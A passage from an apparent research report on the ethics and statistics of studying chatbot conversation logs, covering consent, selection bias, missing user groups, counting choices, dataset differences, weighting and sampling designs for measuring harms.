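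Supporters of research without consent point out that the people worst affected by a harm are often the least able or willing to sign a consent form. Hospitals already let researchers study patient records without consent. Critics reply that patients know hospitals do research, while many people who confide in a chatbot don't know that a stranger might read what they wrote. If users found out from a news story, they might stop telling chatbots when they are in danger.

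These arguments lead to different answers for different records. A board could reasonably approve a study in which vetted researchers read a few thousand unlinked conversations in a secure environment and keep nothing, especially if the company has announced the programme and let people opt out. A board would find it hard to call the risk minimal if researchers read months of one person's linked chats about suicide without that person's knowledge.

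## Whose conversations are counted, and how that changes the findings

Whatever form of consent a holder chooses, some people will refuse and most will never hear of the study. If those people differ from the ones who take part, the results will be wrong. Collecting more data in the same way won't fix this error, which statisticians call selection bias.

Conversations can be lost when people decide whether to take part, when participants decide which conversations to share, and when researchers decide which of those to analyse. Suppose 2% of all conversations involve a user in distress, and at each stage such a conversation is half as likely as any other to be kept. Because the losses multiply, it is one-eighth as likely as any other to be analysed, and researchers will find distress in only about 0.25% of the conversations they analyse.

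### Who takes part

Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users were unlike most people who used Microsoft's Copilot in 2024. They classed users with conversations on 1 to 10 days as low-activity and those with conversations on 26 or more days as high-activity.

| Share of conversations about | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
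| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

WildChat's mix of subjects was closest to that of Copilot's most active users, but still not very similar. It differed from theirs by 0.19 and from that of the least active users by 0.28, where zero means an identical mix. The website that hosted WildChat's chatbots mainly serves people who build AI models, which probably explains the amount of programming in WildChat's conversations. Some people counted as light users in WildChat may be heavy users whose hashed IP addresses changed with their network. This would affect the comparison between light and heavy users, but not the overall difference between WildChat and Copilot.

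Copilot's heavy users behaved differently from light users even in their early conversations. The gap between the two groups was about ten times as large as the change in a typical person over six months. Researchers therefore can't learn about light users from heavy users' early conversations. They have to recruit light users, whom donation studies often exclude. For example, *Bowling with ChatGPT* required at least 100 conversations per participant.

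Use also differs by country. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, studied 686,722 Copilot conversations from 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories. They included at most 250 users from each place so that countries with many users would not dominate the results. In two-thirds of the countries, schoolwork was the main use for most users. Schoolwork was more common in poorer countries (its correlation with income per person was −0.64, on a scale from −1 to 1), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69).

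This may be because students are the first to try AI in countries where it is still new, or because professionals in rich countries have moved to paid products and left Copilot to people with more free time. Either way, a repository that recruits only Americans and Europeans will probably contain too little schoolwork. Researchers who use it to study whether chatbots give students wrong answers or do their thinking for them will miss many of the people most affected.

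In much of Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who speak it. African languages hardly appeared. Models averaged 41% on a test in five African languages, compared with 65% in 12 languages of Europe and the Americas. Models have improved since 2024, so more people may now write in their own language. But a detector of suicidal messages that developers tested on native English could still miss someone describing a crisis in a second language.

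Daepp and Slaughter excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations. They also took equal samples from each country, which makes countries comparable but doesn't describe worldwide use. To estimate a global rate, they would have to give each user from a large country many times the weight of a user from a small one.

### Groups that almost every dataset misses

Minors are missing from most of the large studies. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* excluded them and that people aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages. If 16-year-olds use ChatGPT about as much as 18-year-olds do, the study left out one of the most active groups of users.

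Business customers are missing from Anthropic's pilot, much of Google's ATLAS and most donation studies, because employees can't freely give away their employer's conversations. Their absence matters less for research on loneliness than for research on, say, whether a chatbot gives bad advice to a hospital administrator.

Companion-app users are missing from the big public datasets, which come from general-purpose chatbots, model-comparison sites and paid tasks. Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, over half of them from the two youngest generations, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild*. Those users may matter most for studying emotional dependence, and findings about ChatGPT may not apply to them.

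People using AI agents often reach a model through a developer's software instead of a chat page. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, has records of this kind of use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to study 100 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenRouter is a useful additional holder because it can compare competing companies' models, though its customers are no more typical of the public than WildChat's users are.

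People who have stopped using chatbots are also easy to miss. Someone who deleted their account after a frightening experience has no history to export, and a study of current users will count bad experiences only among those who stayed.

### What participants leave out

Donors are probably most likely to hold back embarrassing conversations. WildChat's users knew beforehand that their conversations would be collected, so they may have avoided writing anything embarrassing. Yan and colleagues call this effect observer bias.

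The way conversations are selected can also exaggerate a problem. People share links to conversations they want others to see, so a collection of these links may contain a higher share of funny answers and spectacular failures than ordinary use does. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that WildChat, which lacked ChatGPT's usual limits on use, may have attracted people who wanted to push the model towards forbidden content. About 10% of WildChat's English conversations are sexually explicit.

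The same paper points out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, although the companies may have included it in a broader category such as creative writing. The real share for ChatGPT is probably above zero and below WildChat's 10%, but neither source can show where in that range it falls.

### What researchers keep and how they count it

Shayne Longpre and Anka Reuel lead the AI Observatory. Guo reports that its 24,521 conversations come from about 5,000 people who consented to the collection and used 52 models between 2023 and 2025. To test how much a researcher's filter can remove, the team applied one that Anthropic has used to select work-related conversations, and found that it would drop 48% of the collection.

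This kind of filter makes sense for a study of the economy, but it removes personal conversations by design, such as those about a relationship or an illness, and these may be riskier. Suppose a harm were eight times as common in the conversations the filter drops as in those it keeps, which is roughly the ratio between personal and technical matters in Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*. The rate across all conversations would be 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 8, or about 4.4 times the rate in the filtered data, so treating the filtered rate as a general one would badly underestimate the risk.

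The Observatory's sample also has only about five conversations per person, too few to show how anyone changed, and an average of about 470 per model. WildChat is one of its seven sources, according to Ready Thoughts' *Bell Captains and Uber Drivers Already Know* (2026), so the sample probably shares some of WildChat's bias towards heavy users. The 48% therefore describes the Observatory's mixture of datasets, and the filter might drop a larger or smaller share of Claude's real traffic.

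Anthropic could settle this by running the filter on a random sample of recent conversations and publishing how much it removes, along with the rate of each harm among the conversations it removes and those it keeps. Anthropic already measures personal use. IANS's *93 pc of AI conversations produce tangible outcomes* (2026) describes an Anthropic report in which personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork products rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

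David Deming, a co-author of OpenAI's study, takes a more favourable view of company reports. On the podcast behind The Context Window's *I read the AI usage reports*, he argues that the three big labs' findings agree far more than they differ. That is some reassurance about the uses all three measure, but the findings could agree even if all three labs left out the same group. According to the podcast's notes, OpenAI's team used WildChat to validate its classifiers. WildChat's users are unusual, so the classifiers might work better or worse on everyone else.

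Researchers can also change a finding without dropping anything, just by counting differently. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, released in October 2026, is based on the ChatGPT conversations of 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to share them for a year. Its published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. Depending on the method, health is one of the following:

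- the main subject of 10.2% of conversations;
- present in 22% of conversations, when a model checks each one for health and emotional support;
- a main or secondary subject at least once for 49% of people.

All three can be correct. A company planning how many medical experts to hire might want the share of conversations, while a regulator asking how many people could receive bad medical advice needs the share of people.

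Whether researchers count every conversation or only one per user matters even more in WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* shows that fiction makes up 34% of the English conversations, but only 7.1% when researchers take one conversation per user. Among users who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. The same few people could dominate any count of failures or harmful replies.

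### Why matching topics doesn't make datasets alike

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, from October 2026, suggests that choosing WildChat conversations to match the mix of subjects in ordinary use would remove only a small part of the difference between the two.

The researchers took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, including both WildChat releases, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareChat and ShareGPT. One of the other two came from paid workers following instructions rather than people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers removed marks that could reveal the source, such as redaction tags, and trained a simple classifier to identify each conversation's dataset from the user's messages alone. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Even between the two WildChat releases, it was right 63% of the time,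 compared with 50% for random guessing.

What people write is more useful to the classifier than how much they write. In a test with three datasets, it was right 69% of the time using only the user's opening message. Using only the number of turns and words, it was right 39% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The researchers then picked subsets with the same mix of topics, tasks and types of follow-up, and similar average lengths. For three pairs of datasets, the classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%. When they instead matched conversations by the classifier's own scores, most of the differences in topic and task also disappeared. So the classifier detects the differences that the categories describe, along with many that they miss.

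Given this study, a researcher can't call a sample representative just because its topics look right. The study doesn't identify any of the datasets as representative, and it can't show whether the remaining differences matter for safety. People on one site might just phrase their requests more politely, which would help a classifier without affecting how often they come to harm.

The differences also affect simulated users. The researchers trained a separate user simulator on each dataset, starting from the same model, and gave every simulator the same 100 maths problems to solve with a chatbot's help. The same chatbot succeeded in 9.6% of conversations with the simulator trained on the first WildChat release and in 26.8% with the one trained on ShareChat.

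The choice of simulator also affected which chatbot looked better. With the WildChat simulator, two chatbots were nearly tied at 9.6% and 10.0%. With the one trained on ShareGPT, the first chatbot won by 24.8% to 14.4%. A company that tests a new model on simulated users from a single dataset could therefore approve or reject it partly because of who used a particular website in 2023. Running the same test with simulators from several datasets takes little extra effort, and a result that holds for only one of them is much less trustworthy.

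### What weighting can repair

The usual correction for an unbalanced sample is weighting, in which people from groups with too few donors count for more. Suppose heavy users are 30% of all users but 80% of donors. A certain harm affects 4% of heavy users and 1% of light users. The plain average among donors is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 1% = 3.4%

To correct it, researchers replace the groups' shares of donors with their shares of all users:

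0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%

This is the true rate. Each heavy donor now counts as 0.375 of a person (0.3 ÷ 0.8) and each light donor as 3.5 people (0.7 ÷ 0.2).

Weighting works here only because light users who donate their logs resemble those who don't. If about half of the light users who suffered the harm refused to donate, the donated logs would understate the rate of harm among light users, putting it at 0.5%.

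| | Heavy donors | Light donors | Plain average | Weighted estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected people donate as readily as others | 4% | 1% | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Half of the affected light users refuse | 4% | 0.5% | 3.3% | 1.55% | 1.9% |

The weighted estimate is now too low by almost a fifth. It is still much better than the plain average, so weighting is worth doing. But researchers can't work out from the donated logs alone which row applies to their data.

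The holder can at least record when donors delete some of their conversations. Suppose 2% of light donors removed something, and none of them already counts as a case. The rate among light donors is 0.5% if none of the deleted chats involved the harm, and 2.5% if all of them did. The weighted estimate then lies between 1.55% and 2.95%, and the holder should publish that range instead of a single figure. The range doesn't account for people who never signed up.

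Weighting also makes estimates less precise, because they then rely heavily on the few light donors. By a standard approximation, 5,000 donors in these proportions provide about as much information as 1,950 people chosen at random.

The loss is serious for rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, a group of 5,000 donors will include about five people affected. Even in a perfect random sample, five cases are compatible with a true rate from about 0.3 to 2.3 per 1,000. With the weights above, the estimate would be 1.0 per 1,000 if four of the five were heavy users and one was a light user, and 1.6 if three were heavy users and two were light. Whether one person is a heavy or light user would therefore change the estimate by more than half.

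If a harm affects one user in 1,000, the Rutgers University panel of 65,689 adults would include about 66 affected people, enough to compare their conversations with other people's. If it affects one in 10,000, the panel would include six or seven. The panel shows that researchers can recruit the tens of thousands of donors a permanent store would need, at least in one country and for one chatbot. But its members chose to join, so its size doesn't correct for the absence of people who would never share their chats.

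### Three ways to get a better sample

To draw a **probability sample**, researchers start with a list that covers nearly everyone, such as home addresses, and pick people from it at random, so they know each person's chance of selection. They can also give a short survey to people who won't donate their conversations, to learn whether they are older, use chatbots less or report more distress than donors.

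The drawback is that researchers must approach many people. A Pew survey of 5,119 Americans found that 49% had used a chatbot and 24% used one daily (cited in Illingworth, 2026, *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*). If researchers approached 10,000 random adults, about 4,900 would have used a chatbot. If 27% of those users donated their histories, as in the Prolific study, the researchers would have about 1,300 histories, and a harm that affects one user in 1,000 would probably appear once or twice. A sample like this is best for measuring common harms and calculating weights for a larger volunteer panel.

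**Company totals** can supply weights more cheaply. OpenAI could publish how many accounts were active on 1 to 10, 11 to 25 and 26 or more days in a given period, by country and age group, without revealing anything about individuals. These totals count accounts instead of people and leave out use of competitors' products. The age breakdown also depends on the company having users' ages right.

Company figures on what people use AI for are a less reliable benchmark. Voss (2026), in *Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks*, describes a working paper by Bick and colleagues that compared surveys of workers with chat logs from OpenAI and Microsoft. The surveys and logs barely matched on which tasks people used AI for, with correlations as low as 0.10. The logs showed no use for one category, "direct organisational operations", which covers 43% of workers. The surveys may also be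 wrong, since a manager might report using AI to run a team when the log shows only a request to shorten an email. Until someone explains the gap, weighting a sample to match company figures on tasks could introduce a new error.

Some benchmarks don't depend on the companies. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* counts unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites from February 2024 to March 2026. Researchers could use this data to check whether a company's country totals are plausible, though it may miss people who use only a phone app. Google's ATLAS could serve as a benchmark for languages, because its conversations cover 140 languages and over 150 countries, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *What Google's new AI study tells us*.

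**Targeted recruitment** uses clinics, support groups, schools or organisations that work in a particular language to reach people a general sample misses. It is the quickest way to find rare harms. Moore and colleagues found their 19 participants this way, when a random sample might have needed thousands of donors to find that many. But it can't show how common a problem is. Their study also lacked a comparison group, which researchers need to tell whether a feature of harmful conversations also appears in harmless ones.

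Researchers could combine random selection with targeting. They would send a short questionnaire to 100,000 randomly selected chatbot users, then ask for chat histories from everyone who reports a serious harm and from one in 50 of the others. If the harm affects one user in 1,000 and everyone affected reports it, about 100 people would report it. At a 27% completion rate, the researchers would get about 27 histories from those people and 540 from the others. Because they would know how many people each history represents, they could still estimate rates.

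This design works poorly for harms that people don't recognise. A man who believes a chatbot has revealed a cosmic secret to him may answer that it has done him only good. He would then have only a 1 in 50 chance of selection, and if the researchers selected him, he would count as at least 50 people. They could reduce this problem by asking about signs such as lost sleep or abandoned work, instead of whether the chatbot caused harm.

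### Which data can answer which questions

| Source of conversations | Questions it can answer | Questions it can't answer well |
|---|---|---|
| A company's full records | How common a known harm is in one product, and whether a new version changed it | What people do with competitors' products, or what happened to them afterwards |
| Public datasets | Whether a method works, and whether a failure can happen at all | How common anything is among ordinary users |
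| A large donation panel | How individuals change over months, and how common fairly frequent harms are after weighting | Harms much rarer than one user in 1,000, or harms concentrated among people who refuse to donate |
| People who report harm | How a harm develops, and what a realistic test should contain | What share of users it affects |
| A service such as OpenRouter | How developers and agents use competing models | How chatbots affect people's private lives |

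Researchers can now check two of these sources against each other. The Rutgers University panel covers American adults' use of ChatGPT from July 2025 to June 2026, and OpenAI Signals publishes statistics on the same product. The Rutgers team could label its conversations using OpenAI's published definitions, weight the panel by age and compare the results for the same months. Close agreement would make both sources more credible on everyday topics such as health and schoolwork. A large gap could result from the panel's reliance on volunteers, what OpenAI excludes or how the conversations were labelled. To find out which, each team could run the other's classifier on its own conversations and share only the totals.
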